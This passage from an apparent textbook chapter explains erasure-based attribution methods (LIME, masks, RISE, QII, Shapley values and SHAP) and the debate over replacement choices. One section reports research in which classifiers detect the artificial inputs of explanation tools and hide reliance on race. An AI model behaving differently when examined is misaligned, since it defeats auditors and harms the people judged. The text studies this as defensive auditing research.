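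The reward also includes a penalty that favours removing whole phrases. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the model removes word $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. The penalty is

$$\gamma \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

summed within each sentence. It counts the switches between keeping and removing, so a run of five adjacent words costs less than five scattered ones.

Li and colleagues tried this on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests had rated service, location, rooms and value from 1 to 5. A guest can praise the location and complain about the rooms, so the removed words show whether a classifier that predicts room ratings relies on remarks about rooms. For each aspect, they chose the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the ratings for the other aspects.

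When the classifier was a memory network, which weights words and sentences by their relevance, the search removed mostly phrases about the right aspect. With a bidirectional LSTM, it had to remove more words, sometimes including passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better classifier, and its accuracy on room ratings was higher, at 39.4% against 29.8%. However, they support the comparison of the removed words with only a few sample reviews. The search also may not find the smallest set of words, and it counts a change in the predicted rating from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1.

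### Redundant evidence

The running example shows why one has to erase features together. At (1, 1), the output of $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is 1. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does setting only $x_2$ to zero, so each input gets a score of zero. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Deleting one "wonderful" from a review that contains two may change nothing, even if the prediction depends entirely on that word, because the other one remains. A single erasure measures whether the model needs a feature when it has all the others, so it cannot distinguish a feature that the model ignores from one that has a backup.

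Searching for a set of features solves this problem but creates another. The smallest set whose removal changes the output is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. However, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is enough to keep the output at 1. There is no basis in the function for preferring one, so a program that reports only one has chosen arbitrarily.

### Combining many erasures

Shapley values average a feature's effect over every set of the other features, which takes a lot of computation. Other methods reduce the computation by sampling or searching the possible erasures instead of trying them all.

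Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum. It describes the input by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that record which parts are present. For text the parts are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME turns grey to remove them. LIME draws many random lists, runs the model on the corresponding inputs $z$, and chooses a simple function $g$ that minimises

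$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$$

The weight $\pi(z')$ is larger for samples closer to the original input. The user also limits how many of the $w_i$ can be nonzero, to keep the explanation short.

In the running example there are only four combinations. Suppose each removed input multiplies a sample's weight by $t$. Solving the fit gives

$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{t}{1+t}$$

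If all four combinations count equally, $t$ is 1 and each input gets one half, so LIME detects the redundant evidence. If $t$ is 0.1, each gets only 0.09, because the one sample that lacks both inputs has very little weight. The inputs' apparent importance therefore depends on how the user defines "near".

LIME can quickly expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of the messages containing it were about atheism.

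LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples because it weights them by how close they are to the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that sampling around the input creates uncertainty that users should not overlook.

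Sampling is unnecessary if one can search for a mask directly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and look for a mask $m$ that deletes little of the image but lowers the class probability a lot:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

Here $\Phi(x, m)$ is the image after deletion, $f_c$ is the class probability, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly deletion is penalized. A companion version searches for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the probability high. Both use gradient descent, which adjusts the mask in small steps, so they need the model's gradients.

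In the running example, a search that starts from the complete input would get stuck. Deleting a little of $x_1$ increases the penalty and leaves the output at 1, so no small step improves the objective, although deleting everything would be best at a low $\lambda$. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by starting from a circular mask that already achieves 99% of the effect of blurring the entire image.

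Their mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" unexpectedly covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, the spoon affected the probability more. After looking at some of the training photographs, they concluded that pictures of chocolate sauce probably contain more spoons than jars. They also checked another method's map, which had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

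Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the search with averaging. RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$R_i = E\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

The masks start as 7 × 7 grids in which each cell is on or off with equal probability. RISE enlarges them smoothly to avoid sharp edges and shifts them at random. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. When a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map highlighted the one black sheep.

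A pixel's RISE score is informative only when compared with other pixels' scores. In the running example, both inputs score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either of them is present. But an input that the function ignores would still score 0.75, the average output over all masks. With too few masks, random noise can hide the differences between scores. RISE remains useful because it needs only the model's outputs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks, as a control for evaluating methods designed for particular kinds of network.

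Recent work has returned to searching for sets of features. A common approach adds one region at a time, choosing whichever helps most. This can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the output is the larger of $0.6x_3$ and $x_1x_2$, all three inputs are 1, and erasing an input sets it to 0. The best single input is $x_3$, which gives 0.6, and adding either of the others to it does not help. The best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives 1, though each gives 0 alone.

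Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image into 64 regions and sample random sets of a fixed size. Their method keeps the best sets and makes the regions that recur in them more likely to be sampled next. There are over four billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, so the method can try only some of them and may miss the best one. In tests on two models that answer questions about images, applying a single mask repaired 94% of one model's hallucinated answers and 96% of the other's.

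*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared ways of finding small sets of words that support a prediction. Each method had the same computing budget and was tested on six data sets. Of the methods compared, which included LIME, only the paper's own local search consistently did better than trying sets at random.

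### Inputs unlike anything in training

A search can also find a mask that lowers the class probability by adding artefacts to the image. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's first attempts, the mask should have deleted a pole from a photograph, but it added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead, and these lowered the probability just as well. To prevent this, they shifted the image slightly at random during the search, built the mask from a coarse grid, and penalised abrupt changes within it. Covert and colleagues regard these additions as key to the method's convincing pictures, which means the pictures partly reflect a preference for smooth masks.

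An image with parts erased may look like nothing the model saw in training. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard image network. For a photograph of a flatworm, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, because it was classifying the pattern of holes. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

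This undermines explanations built on such images. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the explanations agreed with one another little more than random ones would. When they then removed the patches that LIME ranked highest, the prediction changed about as often as when they removed random patches or patches that LIME had chosen for a different network.

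With text, a network may stay confident even when almost all of the input has been erased. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When they cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

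Feng and colleagues repeated this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving about two words on average. People did much worse with the shortened inputs. On questions about paragraphs, for example, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. When people saw the shortened inputs beside versions with words removed at random, they generally had little preference between them.

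Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training teaches a model to give high confidence on real examples but doesn't teach it to give low confidence on meaningless ones. In one example, a paragraph described where two football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question because removing it barely changed the model's confidence, although nobody could then tell which team the question meant. The word's low importance score was correct in this case, and the problem was that the model stayed confident without it.

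The scores were also unstable. In another question, removing the word scored as least important changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. This model evidently did not add up evidence word by word, although a list of word scores suggests that it did.

Hase and colleagues object to unnatural inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output also depends on chance factors such as the random initial values of its parameters. They reject the usual objection, that the cause of a changed output is unclear, because if someone replaces a word and a fixed model's output changes, the replacement caused the change.

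Suppose two people train the same network to judge whether single words are positive, and both copies give "excellent" a probability of 0.95. To explain this prediction, they replace the word with a blank token that never appeared in training and measure the drop in probability. One copy gives the blank 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7, so the importance of "excellent" is 0.65 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Both numbers are correct, but the difference between them comes from how the copies respond to the blank rather than from what they learned about "excellent".

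### What to put in the gap

The simplest choice is to fill the gap with a constant colour, but it can be unclear which colour is being used. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value before they process an image. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying the image by a mask after this subtraction fills the gaps with whatever colour has become zero. That is the average colour, while applying the mask before the subtraction gives black. A constant can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon.

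Blurring a region creates fewer sharp edges than replacing it with a constant value or noise, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it also led to fewer artifacts. But Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains, so an important region can look unimportant.

Inpainting fills the erased region with content that fits the rest of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) does this with a generative model, then searches for the regions whose replacement changes the prediction most. The resulting maps are more compact and have fewer artifacts. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainter to three existing methods and finds that all three become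 more accurate and less sensitive to their settings.

However, an inpainter may put the erased evidence back, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns. Given a dog's body without a head, it may paint another dog's head, and the prediction will not change even if the classifier relies on heads. The explanation also depends on what a second model generates as a plausible replacement.

Some networks don't need anything to fill the erased region. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a set, so Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to remove. The transformer usually kept its prediction or chose a related class, even when much of the image was missing. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's prediction more often than removing random patches, a test that LIME's explanations had failed on ResNet-50.

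The most direct remedy is to train the model on erased inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each text to its training batch, keeping only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. They also compared several ways of replacing words, and although some affected the model less than others, the extra training helped far more. Jain and colleagues had similar success training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing.

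Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about the shortened inputs, which left accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged. After this training, the question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Shortened questions about paragraphs kept about five words on average, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

Teaching the model to handle missing parts is probably the best of these options for someone who controls the training. An auditor of a finished model cannot do this, but can at least repeat the erasure with several fillings and distrust any result that depends on which filling is used.

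### Erasing evidence inside the network

Li and colleagues also erased hidden units, and found that importance was spread more evenly in the higher layers. Removing any one unit there did less harm than removing an important dimension of the input. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied a similar effect in image classifiers, and describe the classifiers as continuing to use visual cues after those cues are removed.

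That description needs care, because removing the cue from the image did change the output. Wang and Lu kept only pairs of images in which it lowered the class score by more than a set amount. They then ran the network on the original image and, at one layer, replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

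$$W_l = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c^{(l)}(x)}{S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{without cue}})}$$

where $S_c^{(l)}(x)$ is the class score after the replacement at layer $l$. A value of 1 means that the replacement worked as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it did nothing.

They tested two networks on two sets of images with known misleading cues, such as water behind most of the waterbirds. In 86% to 93% of pairs, $W_l$ fell to a low value and stayed there for several consecutive layers, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. By then the information had spread to other locations, so clearing the original one no longer helped. This is expected in networks whose layers combine information from different parts of an image. It means that even if erasing one location deep in a network changes nothing, the prediction may still depend on the input at that location.

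The best layer at which to remove a cue varied from image to image, so Wang and Lu trained an extra module to choose the layer and fill in the values there. On the bird images, the module raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 85.7% for editing the cue out of the image. On birds whose background matched their class, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.2% with the module and to 93.0% with image editing.

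## How much did one attribute count in a decision?

Suppose a removal firm uses a classifier to choose whom to hire. The application form records gender and how much weight each applicant can lift, and men on average lift more. The classifier approves few women. If the classifier relies on lifting ability, the firm may be able to defend the result under US law as a business necessity, but this defence is much harder to make if the classifier relies on gender. Correlations cannot show which attribute it relies on, because gender, lifting ability and the hiring decisions all vary together.

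Datta and colleagues use this example to introduce Quantitative Input Influence (QII). The classifier approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the approval rate does not change. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The classifier therefore uses lifting ability and ignores gender. The analyst needs a data set of applicants and must be able to run the classifier on altered records, but does not need its parameters.

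### One attribute at a time

Let $X$ be a person drawn at random from the data. Let $X_{-i}U_i$ be the same person with attribute $i$ replaced by $U_i$, a fresh draw from that attribute's values in the data. The draw takes no account of the person's other attributes. The analyst chooses a number $Q$ that describes the classifier's decisions, which Datta and colleagues call the quantity of interest. The influence of attribute $i$ on it is

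$$\iota_Q(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

For the removal firm, $Q$ is the approval rate among women, and gender has an influence of 0. If that rate rises from 20% to 24% when lifting ability is randomized, lifting ability has an influence of 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. The influence is negative because women's lifting records were lowering their approval rate.

To explain one person's decision, the analyst can let $Q$ be the chance that the person $x$ gets the decision they actually got, $c(x)$. Without any replacement that chance is 1, so the influence is the probability that a random replacement changes the decision:

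$$\iota_x(i) = P\big(c(X_{-i}U_i) \neq c(x) \mid X = x\big)$$

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone it would have approved with an income above €40,000. If 30% of the people in the data earn more than that, income has an influence of 0.3. In data from a richer town, where 60% earn more, the influence would be 0.6 for the same applicant and model. The measure depends on the population the applicant is compared with, so whoever chooses the data set affects the result.

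Averaging this number over everyone gives an overall ranking of the attributes, much like Breiman's permutation importance except that it counts changed decisions rather than errors. An analyst can also ask about the gap between two groups by setting

$$Q = \big|P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{everyone else})\big|$$

Under a rule used in US employment practice, the protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the classifier approves few people. An attribute with a large influence on this difference is a proxy that the model uses to treat the groups differently, whereas many other proxies don't affect its decisions.

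### Attributes that act together

Replacing one attribute at a time often has no effect on the decision. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. Changing only the age or only the income of a young, poor applicant doesn't change the outcome. They also examined a classifier trained on US census records. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no attribute influenced the decision on its own.

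They therefore define the influence of a set of attributes $S$ by replacing all of them at once:

$$\iota_Q(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S)$$

The new values come from a single draw, so they fit one another, but they may not fit the attributes that stay.

The running example, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, has the same difficulty. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Replacing $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 1 because $x_2$ is still 1, so $x_1$ has an influence of 0, and so does $x_2$. If both are replaced with random draws, the output is 0 only when both draws are 0. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average output falls to 3/4 and the joint influence is 1/4.

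To divide that quarter between the two inputs, one can replace them in order and record how much each adds. This is the marginal influence of attribute $i$ given a set $S$ that random draws have already replaced:

$$m_i(S) = \iota_Q(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota_Q(S)$$

If $x_1$ goes first, it adds 0 and $x_2$ then adds 1/4. In the other order $x_1$ gets the quarter. The Shapley value averages over all $n!$ orders of $n$ attributes:

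$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} m_i\big(P_i(\sigma)\big)$$

where $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of attributes that come before $i$ in the order $\sigma$. Here each input gets (0 + 1/4)/2 = 1/8.

The result depends on which values replace the inputs. Datta and colleagues also allow a constant replacement, for example to explain why the model refused one person and approved another. With zero as the baseline, replacing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, so their joint influence is 1 and each input's share is 1/2, as with Integrated Gradients.

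### Why average over every order?

Lloyd Shapley published this formula in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Researchers have since used it to measure voting power, which can differ from the number of votes. In US presidential elections, for instance, a swing state such as Pennsylvania tends to have more power over the outcome than larger states whose results are predictable.

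Datta and colleagues justify the formula by properties that a fair division should have:

- Symmetry: two attributes that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- Dummy: an attribute that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint influence of all the attributes.
- Monotonicity: if an attribute adds at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

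Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity together. Shapley's own proof used additivity instead of monotonicity. Additivity requires that a player's share in the sum of two games equal the sum of that player's shares in each game. Datta and colleagues find little intuitive reason to require this when the game is a classifier's decision.

For an individual decision, efficiency means that the shares add up to the probability that a random person in the data gets a different decision. If the model refuses 95% of people, the shares for a refused applicant add up to only 0.05.

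The theorem makes the division unique only after someone has decided what each set of attributes is worth. In the running example, the shares of 1/8 and 1/2 both satisfy all four properties because they divide different amounts. The properties do not determine which replacement to use, and proponents who call Shapley values the one fair explanation overlook that choice.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a different objection. It counts a feature as irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, and proves that the Shapley value can rank such features above relevant ones. In the running example at (1, 0), $x_2$ is irrelevant in this sense, because $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Yet with random replacement $x_2$ gets a share of −1/8, and $x_1$ gets 3/8. The share of $x_2$ is not zero because, once a random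 draw has replaced $x_1$, an $x_2$ of 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. The proof is a good reason not to read the shares as a list of what guaranteed a decision. But it refutes only that reading, because a feature can affect the average output without appearing in any minimal rule.

The census records have 13 attributes, which can come in more than six billion orders. Datta and colleagues therefore estimate the averages from random samples. For a quantity between 0 and 1, an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ requires about

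$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples, regardless of the size of the data set. An error below 0.01 with 95% confidence needs about 18,400, and Datta and colleagues used 37,000. A full set of Shapley values for one person took 9 seconds for a forest of decision trees and 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a much slower classifier.

### Experiments with income and arrests

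Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on census records, which state whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and on a long-running survey of young Americans, which includes their history of arrests. They trained each classifier with and without gender as an input. They compared the influence of gender with the mutual information between gender and the decisions, which measures how much one learns about a decision from knowing someone's gender.

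| Classifier and data | Mutual information with gender as an input | Mutual information without it | Influence with gender as an input | Influence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Random forest, income | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

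The zeros follow from the definition, since changing an entry that a model does not use cannot change its output. The mutual information between gender and the decisions hardly changed when gender was removed from the inputs, because other attributes carried much of the same information. An influence of zero therefore does not show that men and women fare equally, a limitation that Adler and colleagues criticise.

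Randomising one attribute at a time can help find those responsible for a disparity between groups. In one income classifier, randomising marital status reduced the gap between men and women by 0.09, while randomising sex itself reduced it by 0.07. A classifier's use of an attribute linked to a protected group can also narrow the gap. In the arrest data, randomising drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08.

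In another experiment, Datta and colleagues built discrimination into a classifier to see whether their measure would detect it. They gave everyone a random ZIP code and marked a fraction of the codes as discriminatory. The classifier turned down every member of the protected group who had a marked ZIP code. In the income data, the influence of gender rose almost linearly as the fraction of discriminatory codes increased. The influence of marital status, previously the highest, fell because it now made a difference to fewer people.

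Reports on individuals can't be checked against such a known answer. "Mr X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam in the census data, had capital gains of $14,344, but the classifier put him in the low-income group. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might suspect that he was classified this way because of his ethnicity or country of origin. His Shapley values instead point to his marital status, family relationship and education. "Mr Z" had no history of drug use or smoking, but the arrest classifier flagged him. His report identifies race, birth year and gender as the main influences.

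Publishing such reports could reveal information about the people in the data. Datta and colleagues show that adding a little random noise can protect those people, because changing one person's record hardly alters most of the measures. One record has a larger effect on the disparity measured for a small group, so that measure needs more noise. For a group of 271 people, the noise made the result useless 13% of the time, by the threshold Datta and colleagues set.

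### From QII to SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, now the best-known way of explaining predictions with Shapley values. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and part of QII, all explain a prediction as a sum with one term for each feature present. They proved that only Shapley values give a sum that equals the model's output at the test point, assigns zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's term when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

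Their proof also shows how to repair LIME, whose users choose the weights of the masked samples by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the fit produce Shapley values:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number present in the masked sample $z'$. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the fit must match the model exactly in those two cases. Kernel SHAP is the method that uses these weights. In the running example with zero as the baseline, it always gives each input 1/2, whereas LIME's answer depended on how the user defined "near".

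SHAP is defined using conditional replacement, which fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. This requires knowing how the features depend on each other, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it with independent replacement, which chooses those values without regard to the known features, as QII does. They note that Datta and colleagues' method can then estimate SHAP values directly. Features in personal data are rarely independent, so the two kinds of replacement usually give different results, and researchers soon disagreed about which one an explanation should use.

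### Which replacement is right?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that defining the score by conditional replacement was wrong, and that independent replacement, used as an approximation, was correct. It considers the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. At (1, 1) the output is 1/2 above its average. Independent replacement credits all of this 1/2 to $x_1$. Conditional replacement credits 1/4 to each input, even though $x_2$ does not appear in the formula, because someone who knows only that $x_2$ is 1 can tell that $x_1$ is 1 too.

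Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's attributes from the entries in the computer. Attributes affect one another in complicated ways, but an operator can change one entry without changing the rest. They argue that an explanation of the program concerns the entries, so the right way to calculate the effect of changing one is to draw the others at random without regard to it. They credit Datta and colleagues with having had this idea, at least implicitly.

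They also tested both replacements on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average. Independent replacement came closer to this value, but the result adds little to their argument because the formula already assumes that a feature with zero weight deserves no credit.

Independent replacement, like erasing part of an image, can create inputs unlike anything in training, such as a husband who has never married. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested whether this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of the same hidden value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features had the opposite value. They trained a classifier that detected the outliers perfectly.

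A correct explanation of an outlier should rank the first five features highest. Independent replacement failed to do this in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with more noise. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Independent replacement does worse because it mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Independent replacement gave sex a value of zero in the adjusted version, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both. These results make sense if other features reveal a person's sex. Replacing $x_1$ in the formula with a calculation from those features would then produce a model that makes the same predictions for every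 real person without using $x_1$.

Frye and colleagues think the zero hides the dependence on sex, but it is accurate about which inputs the adjusted network uses. For the removal firm, conditional replacement would give gender some credit even if the classifier used only lifting ability, because gender helps predict lifting ability. An analyst could then no longer tell a firm that uses gender from one that uses only lifting ability, which is the distinction QII was developed to make.

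Conditional replacement also requires another model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, each with its own conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues train a generative model to supply these distributions, or train a second model to predict the averages directly. Errors in these extra models carry over into the explanation.

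Kumar and colleagues add that the shares change when the data include the same information twice. In the running example with independent fair inputs, suppose the data also contain $x_3$, an exact copy of $x_2$ that the function does not use. Under conditional replacement, the shares at (1, 1) change from 1/8 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1/12 for each of the three inputs. The share of $x_1$ falls by a third, although the function and its predictions are the same. Under independent replacement, $x_3$ would get zero, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ would keep 1/8 each. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two replacements a "catch-22" because either one causes serious problems.

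*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg and Lee helped to write, argues that neither independent nor conditional replacement is right in general. It recommends independent replacement for someone who wants to know how a bank's model works, and conditional replacement for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model.

Their evidence for the first case comes from a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they changed the highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked using independent replacement. This was guaranteed, because in a model of this kind a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in the log odds from setting that feature to its average. The example therefore shows what the value means but does not separately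 test it.

The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Conditional replacement spread the credit across similar genes and recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer the resulting list, even though it includes genes the model ignores.

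This division resolves most of the dispute, but an auditor who suspects discrimination may need both methods. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the inputs. It could similarly reveal that a model relies indirectly on a protected attribute its developers left out. Independent replacement could then help identify the inputs responsible. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each Shapley value into one part due to the model and another due to the dependence between features.

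### Models that look harmless under examination

A dishonest developer can also exploit the impossible combinations of attributes that independent replacement creates. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can behave one way on real inputs and another way on the artificial inputs these methods generate. An explanation computed from the artificial inputs then describes behaviour that real people never encounter.

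"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes classifiers that judged real cases by race or gender alone, for example when predicting which of 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend. When a case looked artificial, as the altered copies that LIME tests often do, the classifier used a harmless feature instead. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in two data sets and for 91% in a third. In one explanation, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0.

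SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the classifier used one harmless feature, the deception succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases, but when it used two together, race dropped out of first place in only about 70%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. The classifiers designed to fool SHAP also agreed with the openly biased ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those designed to fool LIME always agreed with them.

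The deception also fails if the classifier cannot reliably recognise artificial inputs. Frye and colleagues propose conditional replacement as a defence, because it tests the model only on realistic inputs. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same explanation, so a developer cannot alter the explanation by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. In practice, the protection depends on how well another model can generate realistic inputs.

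These particular classifiers decided real cases by race or gender alone, so comparing their decisions for real people of different races or genders would have revealed the bias without any explanation method. Such a comparison cannot show which entry caused the difference, but an auditor should make it before trusting a reassuring list of influences.

### A legal right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a Vienna court asked what that phrase meant.

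In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For profiling like that in the case, the Court said, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

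A company cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when granting it would compromise a trade secret.

The Court's suggestion closely resembles a report on what happens when inputs change, but it does not specify which data to vary, by how much, or whether to vary several items together. These choices matter because for more than half of the people in Datta and colleagues' census experiment, changing any single item on its own would have made no difference. A company that varied only one item at a time could truthfully tell them that none of their data had changed the result. A useful explanation would have to include the effects of changing several items together.

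A list of Shapley values would not answer the customer's question either, because it does not show which changes would have led to approval. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, whose average in the population is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. This score is the maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it, even though the large positive Shapley value might suggest that raising $x$ would help. A later theorem limits more generally what SHAP values can reveal about the effect of such changes. To learn what would have changed the decision, the customer needs a direct answer, such as the income at which the model would have approved the contract with her other data unchanged.

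## Can an attribute matter if the model never sees it?

A lender can leave race out of a loan model and still treat applicants differently by race. Adler and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which the decision process excluded race but used the postcode, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. The postcode is then a proxy for race, meaning a feature that partly or wholly predicts it.

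Changing only the race entry would not change such a model's decisions, so race has no direct influence. Randomising race and postcode together would show their joint effect, but it would also destroy any other information in the postcode that bears on the loan and would miss other proxies. Adler and colleagues set out to measure the indirect influence of race, which is its effect on the output through all the features that carry information about it.

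### Making an attribute unpredictable

Their method rests on the principle, from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), that you can estimate how much information the data hold about an attribute by trying to predict it from the other features. If no function can predict race from the other features, they contain no information about it. The auditor therefore changes those features just enough to make race unpredictable, runs the same model on the changed data, and records how far its accuracy falls.

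Ordinary error rates are a poor measure of predictability. If 90% of applicants are white, guessing "white" every time is wrong in only 10% of cases, although the guess uses no information. The balanced error rate averages the error over the $K$ groups, however large each one is:

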